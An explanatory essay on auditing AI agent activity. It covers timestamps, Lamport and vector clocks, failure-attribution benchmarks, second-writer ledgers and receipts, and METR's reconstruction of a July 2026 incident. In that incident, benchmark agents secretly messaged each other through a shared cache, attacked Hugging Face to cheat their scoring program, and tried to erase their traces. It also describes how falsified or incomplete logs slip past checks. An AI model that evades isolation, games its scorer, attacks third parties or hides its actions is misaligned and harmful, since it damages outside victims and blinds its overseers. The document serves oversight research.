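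*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) distinguishes between when an action finished, when the operator's software captured it, and when an independent custodian accepted the record. The custodian must reject a record submitted more than 300 seconds after its capture time. This makes the capture time hard to backdate, but the only rule for the action's finish time is that it can't be later than the capture time. An operator could therefore capture a payment on 12 May and claim that the agent made it on 1 May. The custodian would accept the record, although an auditor could see the 11-day gap.

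Emirdag acknowledges that an operator and custodian who collude can fabricate records together. This version of the draft expired on 15 October 2026.

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), a draft of 7 September 2026 by researchers at Ericsson and Fraunhofer SIT, addresses this weakness by adding more parties. The user, the agent and the outside service each produce their own records. An auditing service registers the important ones with a public log before they leave the operator's systems, or as soon as the network allows. The draft calls for several logs where one might be compromised. It does not solve the problem of an outside service refusing to record what happened, or of all the parties colluding.

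### Snapshots of a training run

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit applied the idea of early commitment to AI training, proposing a way for inspectors to check whether a developer had followed agreed rules on large training runs. Software built into AI chips would occasionally save evidence of the model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, for an inspector to retrieve later. The developer would keep enough information about the run to show how it had produced those weights.

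An inspector could then choose a saved snapshot, ask for the matching training record, and repeat a short part of the training to check that the result matches. The developer could not easily invent a permitted training run afterwards, because the invented run would have to produce weights that the chips had already recorded. Like the Agent Flight Recorder, this check works only for recorded activity. Shavit therefore also proposed monitoring the chip supply so that a developer could not gather many untracked chips.

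Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud developed the checking step in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). They have the developer commit to the random seed before training, which limits its freedom to pick a convenient one later. They also use the fact that a model temporarily does better on data it has just seen. If a snapshot does no better on the data that the developer claims to have used shortly before, the claim is probably false. In their experiments, these checks caught a wide variety of attacks, including all those known from earlier work on proving how a model was trained.

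Repeating the training exactly is difficult because different chips round numbers slightly differently, and these differences grow as training continues. An honest repeat may therefore produce different weights and a completely different hash. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) had the developer train at higher precision and record how it rounded certain values. They used this record to reproduce training exactly across three types of Nvidia chip. Their largest model was a version of GPT-2 with about 117 million weights, far smaller than today's leading models, so the cost for a large training run remains uncertain.

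## Putting events in order without clocks

An examiner can sometimes put events in order without knowing when any of them happened. If one agent's message contains a random number that another agent generated, the number was generated before the message was written, whatever the two machines' clocks showed. *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Lamport, 1978) uses this idea to define a precise relation between events, called *happened-before*.

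Lamport describes a system as a set of processes that send each other messages. The events in each process form a definite sequence, as they do in a harness that runs one tool call at a time. Event *a* happened before event *b*, written *a* → *b*, if any of these conditions holds:

1. *a* and *b* are in the same process, and *a* comes first in its sequence.
2. One process sends a message at *a*, and another process receives it at *b*.
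3. *a* happened before some third event, which happened before *b*.

Two events are *concurrent* if neither happened before the other. *a* → *b* means that *a* could have affected *b*, so neither of two concurrent events could have affected the other, though they may be hours apart. Lamport counts only messages that a process actually sent, so an examiner can work out the relation from a complete record of the run.

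The result depends on what the examiner treats as one process. If a harness runs several tool calls in parallel, their events don't form a single sequence, and the order of the lines in its log may not show the order in which the events happened. The examiner then has to treat each call as a separate sequence.

### Counters instead of clocks

A *logical clock* is a counter that orders events by which could have influenced which, and does not measure time. In Lamport's version, each process keeps one counter, increases it between any two of its events, and attaches its value to every message it sends. A process that receives a message raises its own counter, if necessary, above the attached value.

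If *a* → *b*, these rules guarantee that *a* has the lower number. The reverse does not hold, because an event can have a lower number than another event it could not have influenced.

A *vector clock* removes this ambiguity by keeping a separate counter for every process. According to *Who invented vector clocks?*, Colin Fidge published the idea in 1988 and Friedemann Mattern in 1989, apparently without knowing of each other's work. Under the rules in *The Computer System Trail* (2026), a process adds one to its own counter at each event and sends its whole list of counters, the vector, with each message. When it receives a message, it also compares the message's vector with its own and keeps the larger number for every other process.

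Suppose agent A writes a file, agent B reads it, and agent C works alone. The file carries A's counters, so writing it counts as sending a message and reading it counts as receiving one.

| Event | Lamport's counter | Vector [A, B, C] |
|---|---|---|
| A writes the file | 1 | [1,0,0] |
| B reads the file | 2 | [1,1,0] |
| C's first event | 1 | [0,0,1] |
| C's second event | 2 | [0,0,2] |
| C's third event | 3 | [0,0,3] |

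One event happened before another exactly when its vector is smaller, as *Lamport's Arrow of Time* (2026) notes. A vector is smaller than another if none of its numbers is higher than the matching number in the other and at least one is lower. By this test, A's write happened before B's read. C's first event has a lower first number but a higher third number than both A's write and B's read, so it is concurrent with each of them.

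C's third event has Lamport number 3 and B's read has 2. An examiner who sorted by these numbers would place C's event after the read, although neither influenced the other. Their vectors, [0,0,3] and [1,1,0], show that the two events are concurrent.

Lamport uses the numbers to put all events in one sequence, breaking ties by an arbitrary ranking of the processes. This helps programs that must agree on some order, for instance when they take turns using a shared resource. But other counters that obey the same rules could give a different sequence, so the order of two concurrent events in the sequence is not evidence of which came first.

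Vectors grow with the number of participants. With 1,200 agents and four bytes per counter, every message would carry 4.8 kilobytes of counters. Neither kind of logical clock measures elapsed time. Lamport points out that without physical time, nobody can tell a failed process from one that is pausing between events. If a harness's counter has stopped at 36, the harness may have crashed or may be waiting for a slow tool.

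### Hybrid clocks

A *hybrid logical clock* produces timestamps that stay close to ordinary clock time and put each event before any event it could have influenced. Each timestamp has two parts, a time and a small counter. At each event, a machine takes the latest of three times: its ordinary clock, its own previous hybrid time, and the hybrid time in any message it has just received. If its ordinary clock is ahead of the other two, the counter resets to zero. Otherwise, the counter becomes one more than the highest counter already attached to that time.

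Suppose A's clock is correct and A writes the file at 14:03:07.100. B reads the file 30 ms later, but B's clock is 80 ms slow and shows 14:03:07.050. Ordinary timestamps would put the read before the write. With hybrid clocks, the write gets (14:03:07.100, 0) and the read gets (14:03:07.100, 1). This puts them in the right order, and the read's timestamp is only 30 ms behind the true time.

Lamport's paper contains a forerunner of this design, in which the recipient of a message moves its physical clock forward if the clock is behind the message's timestamp plus the minimum delay. No clock ever moves back. He proved that if every process obeys the rule, any two clocks eventually stay within about

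*d* × (2*κτ* + *ξ*)

of each other. Here *d* is the largest number of links a message must cross between two processes, *κ* is the clocks' maximum drift, *τ* is the interval within which each link carries a message, and *ξ* is the unpredictable part of the delay. With two links, 50 ppm of drift, a message every 60 seconds and 10 ms of unpredictable delay, the bound is 2 × (0.006 + 0.010) = 0.032 s. This is a limit on disagreement among the clocks, and they could all be wrong about the date together.

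Hybrid timestamps stay short no matter how many agents take part, but like Lamport's numbers they can't show that two events are concurrent. They also spread clock errors. If A's clock is an hour fast, B's hybrid time jumps forward by an hour when B reads the file, and B passes the error on with its next message. Software can refuse timestamps that are too far ahead, but then it must either reject the message or give up the guarantee about its order.

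### Influence through an unrecorded channel

All these methods depend on knowing which messages passed between the participants. Lamport gave an example of what can go wrong otherwise, which he called "anomalous behavior". Someone enters a request on one computer, then telephones a friend in another city, who enters a second request on another computer. The second request may get the lower number, because the system has no information about the phone call.

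AI agents used a comparable channel in July 2026. According to METR, about 1,200 of the agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents wrote messages as directory names in the cache of a shared software repository. An examiner who believed the agents were isolated would have treated every event in one agent's run as concurrent with every event in the others. An agent that joined the attack because of a message would then seem to have had the idea independently. The agent that started the main board apparently made the same mistake, thinking that other agents had discovered messaging in parallel when its own messages had prompted them.

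Lamport offers two remedies. One is for users to give the system the missing information. The caller passes on the number of the first request, and the friend asks for a higher one. Agents on a forbidden channel cannot be expected to cooperate in this way, but investigators can add the missing links afterwards. METR had an AI model search about 1,300 transcripts for the origin of 100 randomly chosen messages, and it found the tool calls that wrote 93 of them. If investigators also find the call that another agent used to read a message, they can treat the two calls as the sending and receipt of that message. This works only for channels they know about, and the agents also used other, less important boards.

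Lamport's other remedy is physical clocks, which rule out the anomaly if they never differ by more than the shortest time in which one process can influence another, apart from a tiny correction for drift. A phone call takes seconds, so clocks that agree to within 32 ms would be enough. A message through a shared cache might arrive within a few milliseconds, and those clocks could show it arriving before its author sent it. Even perfect clocks would show only that a later event could not have influenced an earlier one, not that an agent had read anything.

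If auditors discover another channel, they may learn that two events were not concurrent, but the discovery can't reverse an order that a genuine message has established. A finding that one agent acted after hearing from another is therefore harder to overturn than a finding that two agents acted independently.

### Participants that report false counters

Lamport's guarantee also assumes that every process follows the rules. In the three-agent example, if B's harness reports [0,1,0] for the read instead of [1,1,0], the read appears concurrent with A's write, as if B had never seen the file. Conversely, C's harness could falsely report [1,0,4] for its next event, making it seem that C had received the file.

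Hashes can expose C's false claim. Suppose the rules require any record that follows from A's file to include the file's hash. C can't supply the hash unless it has the file or gets the hash from someone else. The file must also be hard to guess, because anyone can compute the hash of a file that contains only the word "approved". Adding a long random number to the file prevents this. If the hash function is secure, a record containing the hash must have been made after the file, whatever the counters show.

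The hash does not prove that C opened the file, since another agent could have passed on the hash alone. It also does not show whether the file affected C's behaviour. Like a time-stamping authority's token, it dates only the record, not the action the record describes.

Hashes do not help against B's lie, because B can leave the hash out. The missing hash is no evidence that B was unaware of the file. This is a serious gap for oversight, because an agent or operator that ignored an instruction has a reason to pretend the instruction never arrived. A storage service that logs who reads each file could expose the omission, provided that B's operator does not control the service.

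### From possible influence to actual cause

Even a complete and accurate record of the happened-before relation shows only which events could have influenced others. If agent B reads agent A's file and then deletes a backup, the file could have caused the deletion, but B may have been following an earlier instruction from a user. When agents exchange messages constantly, the relation links almost every early event to almost every late one, so it rules out few possible causes.

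To claim that an earlier event actually caused an outcome, we need to ask whether the outcome would have been different if the event had been different. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses this test to define a *decisive error* in a failed run as one whose correction, with later steps adjusted accordingly, would turn the failure into a success. If there are several, the earliest counts as the cause. The paper's benchmark, Who&When, has 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and step in each failure, and were initially unsure about 15 to 30% of their labels. They did not rerun the systems, so the labels are expert judgements about what would have happened.

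*Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (2026) combines happened-before with the counterfactual test. The method first builds a graph of which events depended on which, and discards every event with no path to the failure. It then replays the run with a single event repaired. It also tries repairing pairs of concurrent events from different agents whose effects meet later, since some failures may need two repairs. Discarding events is sound only if the graph contains every relevant path of influence. If two agents had used a hidden message board, the method could discard the true cause before testing it.

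### How accurately AI models find the cause

Most researchers have tested a simpler approach, in which an AI model reads the record of a failed run and names the responsible agent and the decisive step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on Who&When. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 220 failures whose records also include what each agent received.

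| Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best results in 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, automatically generated systems, Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| Who&When, hand-crafted systems, Claude Opus 5 | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Chen and colleagues, full records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, without agents' inputs or background data on the system | 54% | 17% |

Models have improved a great deal since 2025, but they still miss the decisive step in about half of the short runs (nine steps on average) and in most of the longer ones (29 steps on average). The percentages for the hand-crafted systems appear to come from only 28 runs, so each run changes the score by 3.6 points.

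Chen and colleagues' comparison shows how much attributing a failure depends on a record of what each agent received. Without that record, a reader of the log can see only what each agent sent. Chen and colleagues judged that this gap made at least 21% of the failures in Who&When impossible to attribute reliably.

They also define the decisive step differently. If one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, lets it through, they blame the second agent, because the run could still have recovered until then. Under the original definition, the decisive step could well be the first agent's invention. Two examiners using different definitions could therefore agree on every event and its order but blame different agents.

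A model can score well on such benchmarks without tracing a cause. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined a benchmark whose designers had inserted an error into each run. In 310 of 311 runs by one text-game agent, the recorded reasoning stopped at the inserted error, so a rule could find the error by picking the last step with any reasoning. Models trained on the benchmark's labels scored at least 99.7%. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, those models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. Scores for models without this training fell by at most nine points, but none had been above 59% on the original runs.

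*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports a similar shortcut in runs where agents served simulated airline and shop customers. Always naming the last step was right 67 to 96% of the time. In most of these failures, the agent had given up, and by convention the label went to the point where it stopped. Replay could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures (11%). The other failures have no harmful action to find, and the happened-before relation can't place an omission because it orders only events.

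### Testing a cause by replay

Several recent methods test a suspected cause by changing a step and running the agents again. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible if at least one replacement turns the failure into a success. This can flag too many steps, because agents behave partly at random and the new run might have succeeded without the change. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) instead resamples a step and measures how much the distribution of outcomes shifts, though its validation used synthetic cases with known causes.

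In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) measured how often agents recover by chance. They used 62 failed runs in which a single agent did simulated office work for an online shop. An AI model read each run, chose a step and proposed one replacement action. The researchers restored the shop to its exact state before that step, carried out the new action, and let the original agent continue five times. They then did the same with the agent's original action and subtracted its success rate from the new action's.

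When the original action was replayed at a randomly chosen step, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without this comparison, those recoveries would have been credited to the diagnosis. The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the comparison runs, but the differences between models were too uncertain to rank them reliably. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model.

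A repair can succeed without identifying a single cause of the failure. In one failed run that Canale and Soulis studied, the agent had sent an incomplete email at step 43. Seven models proposed a better email, and the agent then succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one in five with the original. Two other models changed step 34 so that the agent looked up an order. The agent then succeeded in three of five continuations, compared with none with the original action. Either change would often have prevented the failure. Canale and Soulis therefore describe their score as a measure of effective intervention, which may not coincide with the earliest cause.

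With several agents, the result also depends on what the researchers hold fixed during the replay. *EDGE* (2026) tests whether one error led to another by repairing the first and checking whether the second still occurs. Every tool returns the same output as before, so the test isolates the effect that passes through the agents' reasoning. But if agent A writes a wrong price to a file and agent B reads it through a tool, B will receive the wrong price again even after the repair, and the test will miss the connection.

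Replay also needs an environment that researchers can restore, such as a simulated shop. They can't take back an email that a real supplier has read. *DCFA* (2026) avoids this requirement by working from the recorded run. For each pair of steps, it assesses whether one came before the other, was necessary for it, and was enough to cause it. A log with reliable counters can show which step came first, but the other two answers remain estimates unless someone can rerun the events.

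## Whether a timestamped record is true and complete

Suppose the harness in run 0417 links the entries of its transcript in a hash chain and gets a token for the last entry from a time-stamping authority. An auditor who later receives the transcript may want to know whether it has four properties:

| Property | Example of a failure | Do the chain and token expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged since the token | Someone later edits the recipient in step 36 | Yes |
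| Written by a certain date | The operator writes the transcript in June and dates it May | Yes |
| True | The harness records "ok" for an email it never sent | No |
| Complete | The harness sends a second email and doesn't record it | No |

Even a perfect timestamp secures only the first two. The harness computes the hashes from whatever it wrote, so a false entry gets a valid hash and a genuine token. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept a similar limit for their recorder. If an attacker takes over the machine, the older entries remain protected, but nobody can rely on the new ones.

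### Why a seal cannot show that a record is complete

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, borrows the distinction between truth and completeness from financial auditing and proves that signatures, hash chains and outside timestamps can't show that a log is complete. The proof compares a history in which an agent sends two emails, both with permission, with one in which it also sends a third without permission and leaves it out of the log. The log, including its hashes and timestamps, is identical in both, so any rule that reads only the log must give the same verdict on both. "Every email had permission" would be false in the second history and "some email lacked permission" would be false in the first, so the only safe verdict is that the log does not settle the question.

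A violation is easier to prove than compliance. If a mail server's log shows that the agent sent an email, and a complete log of permissions has no entry for it, that email disproves the claim that every email had permission.

According to *No Decision Without a Record* (2026), the latest revision of Sharif's draft format for agent records adds signed statements of completeness. By Zhao's argument, such a statement is only the signer's word. It may still be useful, because an auditor could hold the signer accountable for it if another record later showed that an action was missing.

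Records can also be incomplete even when nobody is hiding anything. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), an agent asks an outside service to create a support ticket. The service creates the ticket, but the agent's software crashes before saving the reply. The transcript rebuilt after the restart may show a request with no reply, or no request at all.

### What the Hearsay study found in harness records

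In *Hearsay*, Dai and colleagues checked sixteen agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could verify without trusting the program that wrote it. None kept one. Thirteen had nothing of the kind, and three had only their own append-only logs. An AI model did the audit and had to quote the relevant code for each verdict. A model from another company also found no such record and agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts. The audit left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

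The researchers then ran five of these harnesses on 14 coding tasks. In a separate test, they added a hash chain to a harness called aider and made it falsify its records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote, saying that all the tests had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

SWE-agent, another harness, produced incomplete records even without interference. In 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the record lacked tool calls that the model had made, 37 of 412 in total. SWE-agent accepts one call at a time. When a reply from the model contained several, the harness rejected them and asked for a single call, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. It also rejected calls with an unrecognised argument. These two causes explain 35 of the 37 missing calls, so most of the missing calls were attempts that never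 took effect, but their absence would still mislead an auditor who wants to know what the agent tried to do.

Such gaps were not typical of the other harnesses. The researchers judged that 33 of 365 unaltered records would mislead a reader, and nearly all of those 33 came from SWE-agent.

### What readers could tell from the record alone

The researchers asked three AI models and a panel of volunteers to read the records, name the software fault in each run, and say whether anyone had altered the record. For the second question, the researchers removed, changed or added one item in copies of 115 records. They refined the alterations until a strong model that saw the original and the altered copy side by side could not pick the altered one significantly more often than chance.

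| Reader | Named the fault | Altered copies flagged | Clean records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 85% | 42% |
| Human majority | 11 of 14 tasks | 37% | 10% |

Gemini's detection rate was higher than Sonnet's, at 85% against 49%, but its false alarm rate was higher by the same number of points. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 records are altered. At these rates, Sonnet would flag 49 altered records and 47 unaltered ones. Gemini would flag 85 altered records and about 375 unaltered ones, so an auditor using it would spend most of the time checking unaltered records.

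The models also overrated their evidence. Sonnet labelled 87% of the passages it cited as resting on something other than the agent's own words, but a mechanical check supported only 69%. For Gemini the figures were 96% and 41%, and for DeepSeek 94% and 48%. The supported passages included tool output that the harness had saved, and only 16 to 22% of the citations pointed to material that the harness had not written.

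Omissions were especially hard to notice. When asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Sonnet rejected 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply, but also 5 of the 13 honest ones. DeepSeek rejected 8 of the 14 with a missing reply and 11 of the 14 honest ones. Both did better with the invented sentence, which Sonnet caught in all 14 cases and DeepSeek in 11. This was probably because the record showed no output from the tests the sentence mentioned. Newer models may notice more omissions, but when an omission leaves no trace, Zhao's argument applies to any reader, however capable.

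### A ledger kept by a second writer

Dai and colleagues' remedy is a separate ledger written outside the harness. A harness has to call the model and act on its environment, so the ledger records both. A program that relays messages between the harness and the model logs every request and reply, and the sandbox logs every process started and every file changed.

A mechanical check then compares the ledger with the harness's record in both directions. An item found only in the ledger is a possible omission from the record, and one found only in the record is a possible invention or change. For structural reasons, the check ignores certain items, such as notices that a harness writes for itself.

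| Test | Alterations found | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek runs, five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 (37 with only the exemptions chosen beforehand) |
| GPT-5.5 runs, three harnesses | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 runs, the other two harnesses | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The GPT-5.5 results are the better evidence on false alarms because the researchers set every rule and exemption before those runs. In the DeepSeek test, they added some exemptions after reading the records. The check also reported missing calls in 15 of the 84 clean records, but SWE-agent had in fact left those calls out.

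The researchers also gave an AI model the rules and the ledger and had it try to get 100 fabrications past the check. The check caught all 65 that contained new text and missed all 35 that reused a genuine passage from the record. With a one-line fix, the check caught all 50 attempts in the second half of the test, but it also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

A harness might also give the model false information. In 11 runs, the researchers changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached the model or the record, so the model side of the ledger also contained the false result. But the environment side had logged the exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded, which revealed the false result in all 11 runs.

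### What the ledger misses

The ledger records content only if it passes between the harness and the model. A harness doesn't send the last tool output of a run back to the model, so it can change that output without creating a mismatch. The exit code may reveal a false test result, but not a changed price in a file. The ledger also omits actions that bypass both logging points. In the 84 GPT-5.5 runs with the first three harnesses, the sandbox blocked every other network route, and no outside connection succeeded. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest, but have not built, another safeguard for their own recorder. The program that passes on tool calls would run in a trusted execution environment, so that outsiders could check that it was the published version.

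The tests covered coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so they don't show how well the method works on runs that last days or involve hundreds of agents. The added storage and delay seem manageable. The ledger needed 1.08 times as much storage as the records it checked, or 2.78 times as much the way the researchers actually stored it, and relaying a model call added about a millisecond.

Collusion is harder to deal with, because the operator runs both the harness and the ledger and could falsify both so that they agree. Dai and colleagues therefore retrieved the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 runs, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. These copies don't cover the environment side. They also give no independent check when an AI company tests its own model, because the company is then both operator and provider.

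### Receipts from the receiving service

The service that an agent calls can also act as a second writer. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes a protocol called Sello for this purpose:

1. The agent presents an authorisation token containing an encryption key that belongs to its owner, the person or organisation it acts for.
2. The service carries out or refuses the request. It then writes a receipt with the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the result and the time.
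3. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it and sends it to a public append-only log.
4. The owner later finds the receipts in the log, checks the signatures and decrypts the contents.

The agent and its operator can't forge a receipt without the service's signing key. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the agent's own software signs the receipts instead, so an operator who controls that software could sign a false one. These receipts can still show that a model claimed five search results when the tool returned three.

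Each Sello receipt has two timestamps, one from the service and one that the public log assigns when the receipt arrives. A dishonest service can backdate its own timestamp but not the log's. The log's timestamp may be well after the action, because a service can answer the agent first and submit the receipt later.

Receipts don't guarantee completeness either. An agent that acts without calling a participating service leaves no receipt, and the log's operator could return only ten of twenty receipts, all ten of them valid. A service could also collude with the agent's operator. The largest obstacle is adoption, which Figuera put at zero in 2026. Creating a receipt took only about 0.45 milliseconds of computing time, but services have little reason to issue them.

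Auditors can ask for a service's ordinary logs, but these may not explain a discrepancy. In one of Zhao's invented cases, an agent's signed log contains three emails, while the mail gateway's log contains four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that isn't logged, its log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the account. Zhao calls the case "undecidable" until another record identifies the sender.

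### A second timestamp for the same event

Dai and colleagues compared the contents of the two accounts but not their clocks. But a second writer also supplies a second timestamp, from which an auditor can infer how far the clocks disagree.

Suppose the harness logs the start of the email call at 14:03:07 and its return at 14:03:11, while the supplier's mail server logs the email's arrival at 14:13:09. The email must have arrived during the call. The server's clock is therefore ahead of the harness's by between

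14:13:09 − 14:03:11 = 9 min 58 s

and

14:13:09 − 14:03:07 = 10 min 2 s.

At least one clock must be wrong by 4 minutes 59 seconds or more, but these timestamps don't show which one. If other evidence shows that the server was within a second of UTC, the harness's clock was between 9 minutes 57 seconds and 10 minutes 3 seconds slow. That range is narrow because the call took only four seconds, whereas an hour-long call would leave a range about an hour wide.

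Outside records can also establish the earliest and latest times an action could have happened, whereas a time-stamping authority's tokens usually do this only for the log entry about it. In another of Zhao's invented cases, a server logs a person's approval of an email at 10:02:11, the agent logs sending it at 10:02:14, and the mail gateway logs its delivery at 10:02:15. If the server's and gateway's clocks are each accurate to within one second, and the gateway refuses any email without prior approval, the agent must have sent the email between 10:02:10 and 10:02:16, whatever its own clock showed.

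This reasoning fails if the clocks share an error, as they may when the ledger is on the same machine as the harness. The ledger's timestamps also need protection. In Dai and colleagues' version, each row's hash does not cover the row's timestamp, and a public service dates only the newest row. An operator with full control of the database could therefore change the times of older rows without breaking the hash chain.

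## Reconstructing the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well AI models exploit software flaws. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the unauthorised message board attacked Hugging Face. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible. The agents were trying to cheat the program that scored them, and METR found that they searched Hugging Face's systems mainly for information about that program. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, and on 16 July it announced the attack without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were involved, though its monitoring tools had been raising alerts about agents since June.

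Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI working out what the agents had done and when.

### The surviving records

| Record | Who wrote it | Times it contains |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,300 transcripts | OpenAI's harness | Approximate start and end of each run |
| Copy of the message board, about 1.2 million entries | The agents wrote the text, and OpenAI's software repository stored it | A time for each entry |
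| Logs of the attack, more than 17,000 actions | Hugging Face's systems | Times of actions |
| Logs of an outside sandbox | A system that neither company ran | Times of actions there |

Most of the 1.2 million board entries are fragments of about 6,000 files, which the agents had to split to share. The outside sandbox was a computing environment that a customer had rented from the cloud company Modal. The agents took it over on 9 July and used it as a base for the attack.

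More evidence turned up later on public websites. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published in September, uses only public information, including traces that the agents had left online. It also reports that the agents tried to remove such traces.

OpenAI supplied METR with both the transcripts and the copy of the board, although its own agents were under investigation. METR couldn't search OpenAI's systems itself, so it had to test whether the data were complete. OpenAI first selected about 285 transcripts that matched known signs of the attack, but these contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then ran a simple search for the board's location and provided the 1,196 transcripts it found, some of which were already in the first set. METR could link 99 of the 100 messages it sampled to agents in the combined set, so the set is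 probably missing very few of the agents that used the board.

Agents could have changed or deleted entries on the board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because they had gained administrator access to the repository on 13 July, according to OpenAI's report. METR saw agents try to delete messages but never succeed, and it considers major changes unlikely. But it had no transcripts from 19 July, when agents broke further into the systems that ran the repository.

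### How METR dated single actions

Some agents ran for days, and their transcripts gave no times for single actions. OpenAI said that it couldn't recover these within the available time and computing budget. METR therefore estimated them:

1. It looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by running a command that prints the date or by receiving a fresh, dated reply from a website. These moments served as time anchors. Many existed only because the agents had reached the internet, which OpenAI had not intended.
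2. A program checked that each time came from the result of the matching tool call and not from some other date in the text. It rejected times that conflicted with the start and end of the run or with the order of the transcript. For the early part of a run, METR sometimes used the time of the agent's first post on the board.
3. Between two anchors, METR spread the elapsed time evenly over the messages in the transcript, counting each action and each passage of reasoning as one message.
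4. Before the first anchor or after the last, METR continued the trend if at least four nearby anchors lay close to a straight line. Otherwise it used the approximate start or end time of the run as the missing anchor.

If anchors at messages *a* and *b* have times *t*ₐ and *t*ᵦ, the estimate for message *n* between them is

*t*ₐ + (*n* − *a*) / (*b* − *a*) × (*t*ᵦ − *t*ₐ)

Suppose an agent saw the time 10:00:00 at message 200 and 10:20:00 at message 240. The 40 steps between them took 20 minutes, or 30 seconds each on average. Message 210 is ten steps after message 200, so its estimated time is 10:05:00.

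The estimate is wrong if the steps took unequal times. Suppose one slow tool call took 13 minutes 30 seconds and the other 39 steps took 10 seconds each:

| Position of the slow call | True time of message 210 | Error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Before message 210 | 10:15:00 | 10 minutes too early |
| After message 210 | 10:01:40 | 3 minutes 20 seconds too late |

Whichever is the case, message 210 came between 10:00:00 and 10:20:00 if the anchors are right and the transcript is in order. This range, the uncertainty interval, is less convenient than a single estimate, but it doesn't depend on all steps having taken equally long.

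The anchors may also be wrong, because the falsified tool results in about 7% of the transcripts could include false dates. METR's check against the order of the transcript would catch a date wrong by a day, but probably not one wrong by a few minutes.

### How accurate the estimates are

To test the method, METR removed one anchor at a time and estimated its time from the surrounding anchors. It did this about 139,000 times, or more than 100 times per transcript on average.

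| Measure | Error |
|---|---|
| Median | About 12 seconds |
| 90th percentile | About 1 minute |
| 99.8% of estimates | Within 5 minutes |
| Fifth-largest error | About 20 minutes |
| Largest error | About 9 hours |

These figures probably make the method look more accurate than it is for a typical action. METR could test estimates only at anchors, where it knew the true time, and it used only anchors with others nearby on both sides. Anchors tend to cluster, so most of the tests were in stretches where the time is easy to estimate.

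Suppose an agent checks the time every minute from 10:00 to 10:49, and then not again until 20:00. METR's test could remove any of the 48 anchors from 10:01 to 10:48 and would find small errors. The test would not include the nine hours after 10:49, because there is no known time in that period to compare with an estimate, even though an estimate there could be wrong by hours. The 99.8% is therefore a share of the tested anchors, not of everything the agents did.

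METR also asked OpenAI for the exact times of ten anchors and ten actions between anchors. The anchor times were accurate to within a few seconds, and METR's estimates for the other actions were accurate to within a few minutes. The estimates are the more useful check because the transcripts did not show when those actions happened, but ten is a small sample. If a quarter of all such estimates were badly wrong, a random sample of ten would still miss every bad one about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056). The sample also left out actions before the first anchor or after the last, where METR expects some of its worst errors.

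METR developed the method quickly, with a lot of help from AI models. It found some faults in the program and expects others. It believes that most errors are fairly small but that some estimates are off by hours.

### Which conclusions survive the errors

The main steps of the attack were many hours apart, so errors of a few minutes don't affect their order. OpenAI's report gives times for the same steps:

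| Event | METR | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| An agent posts Hugging Face users' credentials on the board | 10 July, about 09:40 | 10 July, 09:41 |
| A malicious dataset makes a Hugging Face server reveal internal data | 11 July, about 04:40 | 11 July, 04:38 |
| An agent runs its own commands on a Hugging Face server | 11 July, about 16:00 | 11 July, 16:07 |

The shortest gap between these events is more than 11 hours, so even the largest error in METR's test, about nine hours, would not by itself reverse the order of any two of them.

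The close match between the two columns is only modest evidence that the times are right, because the accounts are not independent. Both draw on OpenAI's data. METR also took some technical details from OpenAI's and Hugging Face's timelines, and OpenAI's report drew partly on METR's work. The accounts also differ on other details. For example, METR writes that the agent found two working credentials on 10 July, while OpenAI counts 14.

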